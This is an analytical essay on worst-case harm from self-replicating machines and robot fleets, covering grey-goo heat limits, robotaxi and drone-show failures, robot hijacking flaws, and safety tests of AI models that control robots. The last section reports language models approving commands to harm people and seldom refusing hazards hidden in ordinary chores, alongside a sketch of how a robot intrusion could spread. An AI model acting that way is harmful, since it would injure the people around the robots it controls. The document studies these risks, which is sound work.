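### Why the last doublings take nearly all the time

While the machines are few, their heat escapes easily and the population doubles every 100 seconds. In Freitas's example with a temperature ceiling of 27 °C, the population reaches the heat limit after about 95 doublings, which take less than three hours. Its mass is then 50 million tonnes, or 0.001% of the biosphere. From that point the machines can add only a fixed mass each day, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The remaining 17 or so doublings take more than seven months, including 116 days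 for the last one.

Satellites that measure infrared radiation could therefore detect the machines while more than 99.99% of the biosphere was still intact, and Freitas recommends continuous monitoring of this kind. But they would not detect a small population. Seventeen minutes before the machines reached the heat limit, they would produce a thousandth as much heat as at the limit, or about twice the heat of present human energy use. At the limit there would be about 3 × 10²⁸ machines, and destroying 99% of them then would delay their growth by 11 minutes.

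This timetable also requires the machines to be spread over the whole planet. A population that started in one place could travel only about 95 km on the wind during 95 doublings. An accident would therefore first appear as one extremely hot patch, which is easier to see and attack than slight warming everywhere.

### Correcting the 20 months

The 20-month figure covers only the last doubling. By Freitas's own rule, all the heat-limited doublings together take about twice as long, or 40 months. But his estimate of the biosphere is too large. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) combined hundreds of studies and estimated 550 billion tonnes of carbon, half of Freitas's number, with a 1.7-fold uncertainty. Halving the carbon halves the heat, which brings the total back to 20 months.

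A larger correction is to apply the 100 MJ only to each kilogram of finished machinery, as Drexler's estimate does. Freitas's published times correspond to 100 MJ for every kilogram of the biosphere, most of which could never become machinery. That totals 5 × 10²³ joules, five times the energy he calculates that burning the whole biosphere would release. If the 100 MJ applies only to the machines, and all 550 billion tonnes of the biosphere's carbon end up in them, the total is 5.5 × 10²² joules. At the same 10¹⁶ watts, the heat-limited doublings then take about two months.

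Climate science changes the temperature rather than the time. The machines' heat comes to about 19 watts per square metre over the whole Earth. Freitas's formula leaves out greenhouse gases, as he acknowledges. A similar formula from Balbi and Lingam includes them:

warming = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) × S))^¼ − 1]

Here T₀ is the temperature without the machines (288 K), Q is their heat per square metre, A is the share of sunlight reflected (0.3) and S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,361 watts per square metre). The result is 5.6 °C instead of 4 °C.

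Even this formula holds clouds, water vapour and ice constant. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021) account for changes in all three in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the UN climate panel's assessment. Their best estimate is that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide, which adds 3.93 watts per square metre, eventually warms the Earth by 3 °C. At the same ratio, a permanent 19 watts per square metre would warm it by roughly 15 °C.

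Warming of that size would take far longer than 20 months, because the oceans absorb about 91% of the extra heat. If only the top 100 metres of ocean had time to warm, 20 months at 19 watts would warm them by about 3 °C. Freitas left out both the feedbacks and the oceans, and over this period the two omissions roughly cancel.

Either way, people would notice. A rise of 4 °C in 20 months would be about 90 times as fast as the current record rate of 0.27 °C per decade, according to Carbon Brief's *How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming*. Instruments would detect the heat well before the rise reached 4 °C, since Forster and colleagues measured an accumulation of only 0.79 watts per square metre between 2006 and 2018.

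### Heat per kilogram

The answer depends most on the heat released in building each kilogram, and the estimates Freitas cites differ by a factor of a thousand. The programmer Hal Finney raised this objection in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a May 2000 post to an internet mailing list (Finney 2000). He pointed out that plants, by Freitas's own figures, release only 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix, and that Drexler thought 0.1 MJ possible in theory. At 10 MJ per kilogram, Freitas's seven months would shrink to about three weeks.

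Robert Bradbury, who had commented on drafts of the paper, replied the next day in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000). He argued that early machines would be less efficient than life, which has had billions of years to improve, and that efficient machines would be slow. Living cells move most of their molecules by diffusion, which produces little heat but takes time. He knew of no evidence that a replicator could be both efficient and fast.

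England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, calculated the least heat that physics allows a replicator to release and compared it with measurements of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The measurements imply that the bacterium releases about 5 MJ of heat per kilogram of dry cell, a twentieth of the figure that Freitas uses. It divides every 20 minutes when growing at full speed in a rich broth. That is slower than doubling every 100 seconds, but far faster than the days or weeks per doubling that the heat limit would impose in the final stages.

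The comparison is imperfect because the broth contains ready-made protein fragments and sugar, while a machine that ate wood would first have to break it down. England also finds that faster copying and more durable copies raise the minimum heat released. A bacterium releases less than three times its minimum. These findings make Drexler's 0.1 MJ look doubtful for tough machines that copy quickly, although England did not apply the result to machines.

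| Heat per kg of machine | Freitas's last doubling, 4 °C ceiling | All heat-limited doublings, after the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ | 19 months | 2 months |
| 10 MJ | 2 months | 6 days |
| 1 MJ | 6 days | 15 hours |
| 0.1 MJ | 14 hours | 90 minutes |

The month or so needed to spread is a tighter limit than most of the times in the right-hand column for an accident at a single site, but not for a planned release. The heat limit rules out the two-hour catastrophe at 100 MJ, but it depends on efficiency, and nobody can say how efficient a machine that does not exist would be. It is therefore much less useful in a worst-case estimate than a limit engineers can measure, such as battery capacity.

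### Sunlight and other food

The heat limit applies to machines that release stored energy. Machines that run on sunlight mostly use energy that would have warmed the ground anyway, so they add heat only by reflecting less. Balbi and Lingam give the extra heat as

extra heat = power collected × (A − Aₛ) / (1 − Aₛ)

where A is again the share of sunlight that the planet reflects and Aₛ the share that the collectors reflect. Collectors that reflect 10% would add only 22% of the power they collect. If they reflected 30%, as the Earth does, they would add none.

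Freitas considers two kinds of solar-powered machine. One would operate on bare ground and make copies of itself from elements in rock. If these machines covered all land and used 30% of the visible sunlight, they would take 2.6 years to equal the weight of the biosphere. The other kind would float in the air and take its carbon from carbon dioxide. He estimates that its descendants could block the Sun in about two days, again ignoring the time needed to spread. Growth would then slow sharply because the machines would shade one another.

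Floating machines are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that every scenario permits early detection. Existing instruments can detect a 1% dimming of sunlight, but full shade would follow only three and a half hours later. Freitas suggests that better dust monitors might detect a hundred-millionth of the final population, which would extend the warning to about 14 hours. But the defence he describes, a worldwide fleet of tiny machines that drag nets through the air, does not exist and would need about 24 hours for one pass.

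In another scenario, the machines start on the seabed, where methane deposits hold roughly ten times as much carbon as all living things. Freitas's case for early detection is more convincing here. He calculates that slight warming near the sea floor would reveal a population of about 20,000 tonnes, before it had used a billionth of the available carbon.

### Detection and defence

Finney also thought that Freitas had treated detection as hard and defence as easy. One of the paper's examples is a population of 10²¹ microscopic monitors that enter every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney objected that such monitors would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, while the paper's attackers are less efficient than green plants. The monitors will arrive too late if they take decades longer to develop than the attackers.

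Bradbury replied that the paper assumed comparable technology on both sides, and that defence could start with existing sensors for heat and gases. Breaking a complicated machine takes much less energy than building one. On first reading, he thought 20 months meant everyone was doomed, but he later decided it left a wide margin. He thought preparation mattered more than the exact time, because a prepared defence would take days or weeks to deploy, while an unprepared world would lose whether it had seven months or 20.

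Bradbury's argument holds for the original times but not for much shorter ones. With the corrected figures and the heat output of *E. coli*, the heat-limited doublings would take about three days, less than most of the time he allows for deployment. He agreed with Finney that the paper had not settled the matter and that mature and immature nanotechnology needed separate analysis.

### Whether chemistry allows it

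All these calculations assume that someone could build a machine that assembles molecules at will. Richard Smalley, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, was the best-known critic of that assumption. He wrote in a 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, that such machines would "never" arrive.

Finney (2001), in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, reproduces the core of Smalley's case. A chemical bond depends on all the atoms around it, so a robot that added one atom would also have to control its neighbours, with a separate arm for each. Because the arms are made of atoms too, they would not all fit into a space about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) wide. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would often stick to the arm instead of coming off in the right place.

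Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In letters printed in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), he explained that his machines would push whole reactive molecules together in chosen positions, and that the atoms in those molecules would stay attached to their neighbours without help. Enzymes and ribosomes already build precise structures without fingers, so precise molecular construction must be possible in some form.

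Smalley accepted the example but objected that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, and that nothing built that way can include steel, silicon or other materials that modern technology needs. A machine that worked without water, he argued, would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that controlling the position of molecules would do what water does in a cell, and that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes. Smalley thought that pushing molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that very few reactions would work reliably.

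The letters narrowed the disagreement but did not end it. Drexler's reply refutes Smalley's objection about fingers, but he had only calculations and needed a working device. Smalley showed that the chemistry was unknown, not that it was impossible. The science writer Ball also believes that such nanorobots will not work, and adds that they are far beyond present scientific capabilities.

Smalley's objection does not rule out every kind of ecophagy. A water-based replicator that builds only what life can build, such as a bacterium, would satisfy his conditions. Such a machine would share many of life's weaknesses, including dependence on a narrow range of temperatures and foods. Freitas judged that machines able to consume the whole biosphere would be very difficult to design and highly unlikely to arise by accident.

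### Factories without free-living replicators

Drexler later tried to dispel concern about grey goo. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" that molecular manufacturing does not need small self-replicating machines. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summarises the reasoning that a factory fixed in place is simpler and more efficient, so nobody has a commercial reason to do the difficult extra work of making a machine that can survive and reproduce outdoors. He compares the factory to a desktop printer.

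This is a good argument against runaway replication starting by accident. A factory that needs purified chemicals and mains electricity stops when they run out, and one mistake cannot turn it into a free-living replicator. The argument is weaker against deliberate use, because a malicious designer does not need a commercial reason to build such a replicator. Drexler grants that physical law does not forbid runaway replication, but he considers it a distraction from the larger danger of what people would choose to do with such powerful factories while competing for money and military advantage.

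The factories could still multiply. Drexler wrote in his letters to Smalley that they could build more factories, and Freitas cites Drexler's estimate that a molecular manufacturing system could produce its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. The number of factories would depend on supplies of chemicals and power, which act as vitamin parts. A state that controlled those supplies could make weapons or robots extremely quickly without releasing any replicator.

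*Self-replicating machines and risk*, published by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, calls self-replication "essentially worthless" as a measure of risk. It compares two hypothetical desktop factories. The first makes tiny building blocks from simple chemicals and assembles them into products, but cannot make all of its own machinery. The second buys finished blocks and only assembles them, so it can easily copy itself. A government that wanted to master the technology would learn far more from the first factory, even though it cannot copy itself.

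The example shows that the ability to copy itself does not make a machine dangerous, but not that replication is irrelevant. Neither factory could run out of control, because both need supplies that somebody has to sell them. The danger of a runaway depends on whether a machine can copy itself from things it finds outdoors.

### Bacteria, invaders and locusts

Organisms that copy themselves using material from their environment are everywhere. If *E. coli* kept dividing every 20 minutes, a single cell would need about 102 doublings, or a day and a half, for its descendants to outweigh everything now alive. In practice, food soon runs out, wastes build up, and viruses and other microbes attack. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the world's bacterial mass lies deep underground, where cells take between several months and thousands of years to replace themselves. Growth across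 a continent therefore can't be predicted from a doubling time measured in rich broth, which a replicator can sustain for only a few hours.

Invasive species show how a successful replicator spreads over land. In 1937 the statistician Ronald Fisher derived a formula for the speed of the advancing edge:

front speed = 2 × √(r × D)

where r is the growth rate while the population is sparse and D measures how quickly individuals scatter. The speed stays constant because, as in a colony of machines that stay put, only the edge can grow. Muskrats that people released near Prague in 1905 spread across central Europe in roughly this way. The square root of the area they occupied grew almost in a straight line with time.

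The front's speed depends on the square root of r, so a replicator that multiplied 100 times as fast would advance only ten times as fast if it dispersed the same way. This limits how much an attacker could gain from rapid copying alone. But ships, vehicles and storms can carry an invader far beyond the front, where it can start new colonies, so a constant speed is not a firm upper limit.

Desert locusts are closer to the popular picture of grey goo. In good conditions they multiply about 20-fold in a three-month generation, doubling about every three weeks. A square kilometre of dense swarm can hold 80 million locusts. Each eats about its own weight of 2 grams a day, so together they eat about 160 tonnes of plants a day. Dry weather, cold and shortage of food eventually end every outbreak. No swarm has consumed more than a tiny part of the biosphere, but locusts have caused famines by eating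 crops.

People depend on a small part of the biosphere, so the limits on consuming all of it are poor limits on human deaths. Bar-On and colleagues put crops at about 10 billion tonnes of carbon, only 2% of all plant matter. Turning that carbon into machines over a year at 100 MJ per kilogram would release about 0.06 watts per square metre worldwide, close to the heat from present human energy use. Total ecophagy would be conspicuous in the global heat balance, but the loss of all the world's crops would hardly change it.

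Bradbury found it reassuring that no single species has ever taken over the world. That record is strong evidence that replicators won't take over if other organisms can eat or infect them, but weaker evidence if other organisms can't. In 2024 a group of scientists warned that bacteria built from mirror images of life's normal molecules might escape many of the immune defences and natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Nobody has made such bacteria, and the group recommended against making them without strong evidence that they would be safe.

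## Accidents, outages and intrusions in civilian robot fleets

Nobody has built a machine that can sustain itself from its surroundings, but factory robots, driverless taxis and robot vacuum cleaners have been in use for years. Records of what went wrong with them cover both single accidents and failures of many machines at once.

### Industrial robots

In 1979 a robot arm struck and killed a worker at a car plant, the first such death in the United States. The robot kept working, and nobody found the worker for half an hour. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched a government census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and found 41 deaths, about 1.6 a year. In 32 cases the robot was moving under its own power when it hit or crushed the worker. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance, and in half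 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault.

Layne thinks the word search missed some deaths. An earlier count by the same government institute found at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to EHS Today. So the total can change by half depending on how researchers define a robot and search for deaths.

Calculating a death rate per robot-year also requires the number of robots in use, which Layne does not give. *OUTPUT*, an article on robots in dance, cites an estimate of 2.5 to 3.5 million industrial robots worldwide. Dividing the American deaths by the larger number gives one death per 2.2 million robot-years, which must be too low because most of those robots are in other countries. If American factories had used an average of 150,000 robots, an invented figure, the rate would be one death per 95,000 robot-years, or one per 59,000 using the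 higher count of deaths. The rate has probably fallen over time, since yearly installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000 between 1993 and 2017, while American deaths stayed at seven to nine in each period of five or six years.

Injuries are much more common than deaths. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, about 54 a year. In 85% of them the worker needed only medical care or no more than a week off. One worker died and six could never work again. Yearly claims fell by 51% over the period, which Suresh and colleagues attribute partly to new safety standards. They also cite 77 severe robot injuries that American employers reported to the federal safety regulator between 2015 and 2022. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* lists 369 accidents that injured operators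 in South Korea between 2009 and 2019.

None of these studies counts the robots, so their totals cannot be converted into rates. Some of the Ohio claims also have little to do with anything a robot did. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as lifting parts, and in 19% the robot had no power at the time.

Injury rates for warehouses full of mobile robots are harder to find. The Ohio data contain only four claims from transport, warehousing and utilities in 20 years, but this is poor evidence that robot warehouses are safe. The data exclude companies that insure themselves, and a search for robot-related words would miss a claim from a worker who strained their back keeping up with the machines.

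Fixed robots account for 34 of the 41 deaths Layne counted and 87% of the Ohio claims. A fixed robot can reach only as far as its arm extends, so a person has to come within that distance to get hurt. Humanoids and delivery robots can move toward people, so the factory record offers almost no guide to how often a fleet of them would injure someone.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, publishes the best data on mobile robots that operate in public. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and it compares their crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets.

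Converting these rates to car-years requires knowing how far each car drives in a year. Waymo's total rose from 169.9 million miles to 220.6 million in the three months to the end of March, an increase of 50.7 million. The fleet had 3,791 cars in May (Park, 2026, *Waymo Halts Robotaxis in 5 Cities as Flood Patch Fails in Atlanta*), so each car drives about 53,500 miles a year on average.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Average interval for one Waymo car |
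|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 28 years |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 64 years |
| An injured pedestrian | 0.03 | 0.34 | 720 years |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1,700 years |

Each interval would be almost a quarter shorter with earlier figures of about 3,000 cars (The Verge) and over 4 million miles a week (Waymo).

Per mile, Waymo's cars have less than a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers. The difference per car is much smaller, because a robotaxi is on the road most of the day. A person who drove 12,000 miles a year at the human crash rate would have an injury crash about every 22 years, compared with about every 28 years for a Waymo car. The rate per car is the relevant one for estimating the harm from a given number of machines.

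The serious-injury figure rests on only three crashes, so the true rate could be three times as high. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and 88 of the injury crashes were rear-end collisions. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car hit a child near a school, which led to a federal investigation. Waymo says the car had braked from about 17 mph to about 6 mph before the impact. The child reported minor injuries.

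The comparison has several gaps. The human benchmark excludes freeways. Waymo leaves out crashes where nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed. It corrects the human figures for unreported crashes only in the any-injury category, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse in the other categories. All the data come from one company, and other operators may have better or worse records.

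Ordinary accident rates are also a poor guide to how much harm each machine would do in a malfunction. Assuming Waymo's cars average 15 mph, they have one serious-injury crash per 6 million hours of driving. The faulty delivery robots in the invented city caused one per 500 hours, a rate 12,000 times higher. Waymo's rate describes machines whose protective functions are working, but a worst-case estimate has to consider what happens when those functions fail.

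### Robotaxis that stopped together

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars got past more than 7,000 dead traffic lights that day, but that a surge of requests caused a backlog. Mobile phone networks also failed, which may have cut some cars off from remote help.

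Such a backlog can build quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that remote staff can answer 600 requests an hour and normally receive 100. If a blackout raises requests to 1,200 an hour, about 200 cars are waiting after 20 minutes, and the next car to ask will wait 20 minutes for an answer. The fleet stalls even though each car is working properly, because all the cars depend on the same few people. Waymo had designed the confirmation requests when its fleet was smaller.

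SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That is more than Axios gives for the whole city, so the count may include some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The company suspended service at about 7 p.m. on Saturday, and its cars were back on the roads on Sunday afternoon, according to Mission Local (2025). At a city hearing in March, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the stalled cars had obstructed traffic or how many cars there were per remote operator.

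Neither Waymo's crash rates nor the harm relation captures these delays. A robotaxi that stops is usually safer than one that keeps going, but hundreds of stopped cars could lead to deaths after an earthquake if they blocked roads that rescuers needed.

A failure more dangerous to passengers happened in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads, a traffic police officer said in a video cited by GDN Online. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries. Some cars stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads instead of pulling over, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that passengers waited for hours and that videos showed other vehicles hitting the stopped cars.

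Hart, a reporter for The Verge, puts Baidu's fleet in Wuhan at more than 500 cars, so roughly a fifth of it may have failed, though nobody has published an exact count. The Chinese government responded by suspending new licences for driverless cars, including those of Baidu's competitors (Bloomberg, *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage*, 2026).

### One flaw in every car

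Weather has exposed a different kind of common cause, a software weakness that every car in a fleet shares but that does harm only in certain conditions. In May 2026 Waymo's cars drove onto flooded roads. Waymo had already sent a temporary fix to all 3,791 cars, but Park reports that it relied on official weather alerts, which came too late for a storm in Atlanta. One car stood in floodwater there for about an hour. Waymo suspended service in five cities on 21 May, and Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) put the number at six a few days later.

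The problem returned in San Francisco on 18 November, when several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. This time Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced the number of cars on the road beforehand. It paused the service at about 11 a.m. and had not resumed it by 3 p.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026).

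Road works took even longer to deal with. Waymo paused freeway rides in May while it improved how its cars handled construction zones. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from freeways because they had entered work zones, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market (Popa 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). So the company could quickly withdraw its whole fleet from a type of road, but six months after the first pause it had not reliably fixed the underlying fault.

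### Drones that fell together

Light shows fly hundreds of small drones under a single program, which makes them the densest civilian robot fleets. In Melbourne on 14 July 2023, 427 of 500 drones fell into the harbour. *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm* (2025), the final report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), traces the failure almost second by second.

The drones could safely fly in winds of up to 8 metres per second, and the wind over the harbour was more than twice that. The control computer displayed the wind speed at the drones, but the pilot did not know it did, and the software gave no warning. Each drone followed its own timed route about 1.5 metres from its neighbours and had no sensors to help it avoid them. Once the wind pushed drones off course, they began to collide.

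The pilot ordered the launch at 6.30 p.m. and told the drones to hold position about a minute and a half later. The first attempt failed because the pilot had not selected any drones. The second reached every drone still in contact, but they could not hold position in that wind. Less than a minute later, the computer lost contact with almost 400 drones within 20 seconds. According to the ATSB, nobody was hurt, partly because the show was over water and the crew kept people out of the area below.

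A smaller failure did more harm in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024, at another show with 500 drones. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the crew had not sent the file containing the final flight paths, and the show's position was rotated by 7 degrees, which brought the flight boundary too close to the audience. About 48 drones appear to have been affected. One, weighing about a kilogram, hit a child in the face and chest and caused serious injuries. The pilot let the other drones finish the show, judging that stopping them in mid-air would be more dangerous.

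Eighty-nine drones came down in Sydney on 25 May 2026 during a show planned to use about 1,000. Six landed on a boardwalk and the rest fell into the harbour (Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* (2026)). The operator blamed an unexpected change in radio conditions that made some drones misjudge their position, and cancelled the next two nights' shows. The ATSB has recorded no injuries and has not yet published its findings (ATSB, 2026).

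The Melbourne and Orlando pilots each had a way to intervene, but neither had a command that would make all the drones safe at once. Unlike a car, which can usually stop where it is, a drone has to keep working until it lands.

### Intrusions

In early 2026 a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wrote an app with help from an AI coding assistant so that he could steer his new DJI robot vacuum with a games controller. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that he found he could also reach nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries. The fault was in DJI's servers, not in the individual robots. Azdoufal could see through the vacuums' cameras, listen through their microphones and view maps of people's homes, and according to TechSpot he could also steer them. The same servers controlled several thousand portable power stations, which brought the number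 of exposed devices above 10,000.

Azdoufal reported the fault and did not misuse it. DJI told DroneDJ (2026) that it had found the problem itself in late January. It sent out fixes roughly two weeks later, on 8 and 10 February, although Gadget Review's *How a Software Engineer Gained Control of 7,000 Robot Vacuums* reports that some security gaps remained. The exposure was a serious invasion of privacy, but a robot vacuum can do little physical damage.

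In September 2025, security researchers published a flaw in two four-legged and two humanoid robot models made by the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* explains that a nearby intruder could take complete control of one robot, which could then pass the intrusion to others within short radio range. Unitree had not fixed the flaw by 20 September. Nobody has reported the intrusion spreading outside research, and TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* points out that any real spread would depend on how owners set up and updated their robots.

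The invented city gives a rough upper limit on how fast such an intrusion could spread. If the 10,000 robots in one fleet moved at random at 1.5 metres per second and could infect each other from up to 30 metres away, each would come within range of about four others an hour. If every encounter passed on the intrusion, the number of infected robots would rise from one to 9,000 in just under three hours. The share of robots under hostile control would grow like a population of replicators, although the total number of robots would stay the same. Disconnecting the robots from the internet would not stop the spread, since the intrusion passes directly between nearby robots.

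In August 2026, researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two new flaws that each let an attacker take over Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid robot. The Hacker News could not confirm that any software release fixed them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

### Why few injuries so far do not limit the worst case

| Event | Machines affected | Share of fleet | Recovery | Physical harm |
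|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco power cut, 2025 | Up to about 1,000 cars | Unclear, possibly most | Next afternoon | Ambulance and firefighters delayed |
| Wuhan outage, 2026 | At least 100 cars | About a fifth | Hours | Collisions, no injuries |
| Waymo floods, May and November 2026 | A few cars each time | Very small | An hour for one car, longer for the service | No injuries reported |
| Melbourne show, 2023 | 427 drones | 85% | Drones lost | None |
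| Orlando show, 2024 | About 48 drones | 10% | Other drones landed normally | One child seriously injured |
| Sydney show, 2026 | 89 drones | About 9% | At least two nights cancelled | None |
| DJI vacuums, 2026 | Nearly 7,000 | Unknown | About two weeks | None reported |

Failures with a shared cause are thus fairly common, and their causes vary too much for any single precaution to have prevented them all. They affected anywhere from almost none of a fleet to 85% of it, which supports starting a worst-case estimate from 100%, as nuclear analysts do.

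The small number of injuries is weaker evidence. None of the eight events in the table, counting the two floods separately, caused mass injury. At the 95% confidence level, that is consistent with a chance of up to 31% that the next event of the same kind would cause mass injury. The next event may well be of a different kind, because fleets are growing. About a thousand cars stalled in San Francisco, while AgiBot alone has built 20,000 humanoids.

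The machines also failed in relatively harmless ways. The drones weighed about a kilogram or less and mostly fell into water. The robotaxis were heavy enough to kill, but in San Francisco and Wuhan they stood still. There is no record of a large fleet of strong machines continuing to move among people after its protective functions failed, so the most important factor for a worst-case estimate has never been observed.

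Nobody in these cases meant to hurt anyone. Azdoufal and the researchers who examined Unitree's robots reported what they found. An intruder who wanted to hurt people would choose the time and place, and would try to keep the owners from regaining control. DJI needed two weeks even with the finder's cooperation, so regaining control from such an intruder could take longer.

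## Tests of AI systems that control robots

Most of the machines in those incidents ran software written for one job, such as driving or flying in formation. General-purpose AI models, the kind that run chatbots, can now control robots too, and since at least 2024 researchers have tested how these models respond to dangerous instructions or surroundings. The results are relevant to how much harm each robot could do and to what share of robots could go wrong together, because a very large number of robots can run the same model.

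### One model in many bodies

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind divides robot control between models. One model plans tasks and talks to people. It passes each step to a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and instructions into movements. The VLA can control a humanoid's whole body or a two-armed robot. A smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself can learn to control a new two-armed body from a few hours of data.

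Robots from competing makers could therefore belong to one fleet without anyone planning it. The robots may also share weaknesses with chatbots. The model card from Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, for the planning model's known limitations.

Suppose a million robots each have a 1-in-1,000 chance per day of making a dangerous mistake. If the mistakes are independent, about 1,000 robots make one each day, and the number is rarely below 900 or above 1,100. If all the robots always act alike, all million make the mistake at once on about one day in 1,000, and none make it on the other days. Both cases have the same average error rate, so a test that measures only that rate cannot distinguish them.

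Real fleets would fall somewhere in between. The usual daily variation in the number of mistakes is

standard deviation = √(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

where N is the number of robots, p the chance that one of them makes the mistake, and ρ the correlation between any two robots, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With ρ = 0 the standard deviation is 32. With ρ = 0.01, a correlation too weak to notice in a test of ten robots, it is about 3,200.

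Copies of a model do not always act alike, because their surroundings differ and the model's output is partly random. They make the same mistake at the same time only if they share a trigger, such as an instruction sent to all of them, a software update, or a new product that appears in thousands of kitchens in the same week.

### Recognising danger in text, pictures and video

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024; published in a journal in 2025) describes the earliest of these tests, in which Hundt and colleagues gave language models written robot tasks and no robot moved. Some tasks tested for discrimination, for example in rescue work or in how close a robot should stand to someone. Others described harmful acts, which the researchers based partly on FBI reports of technology-based abuse. Every model approved at least one command that could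 seriously hurt someone, according to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*. PsyPost's *LLM-powered robots are prone to discriminatory and dangerous behavior* lists brandishing a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers among the approved tasks. A single approval was enough for a model to fail by this measure, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

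Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks began as tests of judgement. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) scores a model by how often it agrees with people about whether something is safe. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) tried to raise such scores with "constitutions", rules in plain language placed at the start of a model's instructions. Automatic amendments to one constitution raised agreement with people from 68.7% to 80.6%.

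*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced the second version, which draws on hospital injury reports and the operating limits of robots, and adds pictures and AI-generated video. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for robot governance, summarises three weaknesses in the models tested. The models understood danger better in text than in video or action. None reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot body. Small models that run on the robot scored lower than large ones in data centres, so a robot that has to work without a connection may have poorer judgement.

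A third version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026 with Gemini Robotics 2. It tests whether the planning model will refuse unsafe calls to the VLA, predict whether a task is possible, and ask a person for help when uncertain. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) also reports that the planner stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear, but it does not give the number of trials. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

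Timing is part of the difficulty. When the planner had to find a moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average. A robot moving at a brisk walking pace covers 1.4 metres in that time, although the test does not measure emergency stops.

### Directing a simulated robot

A model that recognises danger in a written question may still miss it while carrying out a task. SafeAgentBench tests this with 750 simulated household tasks and ten kinds of hazard. According to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), the models refused fewer than 10% of the hazardous tasks. Some models refused openly dangerous requests but complied when the harm was part of an ordinary chore, such as moving boxes to an exit, which blocks an escape route.

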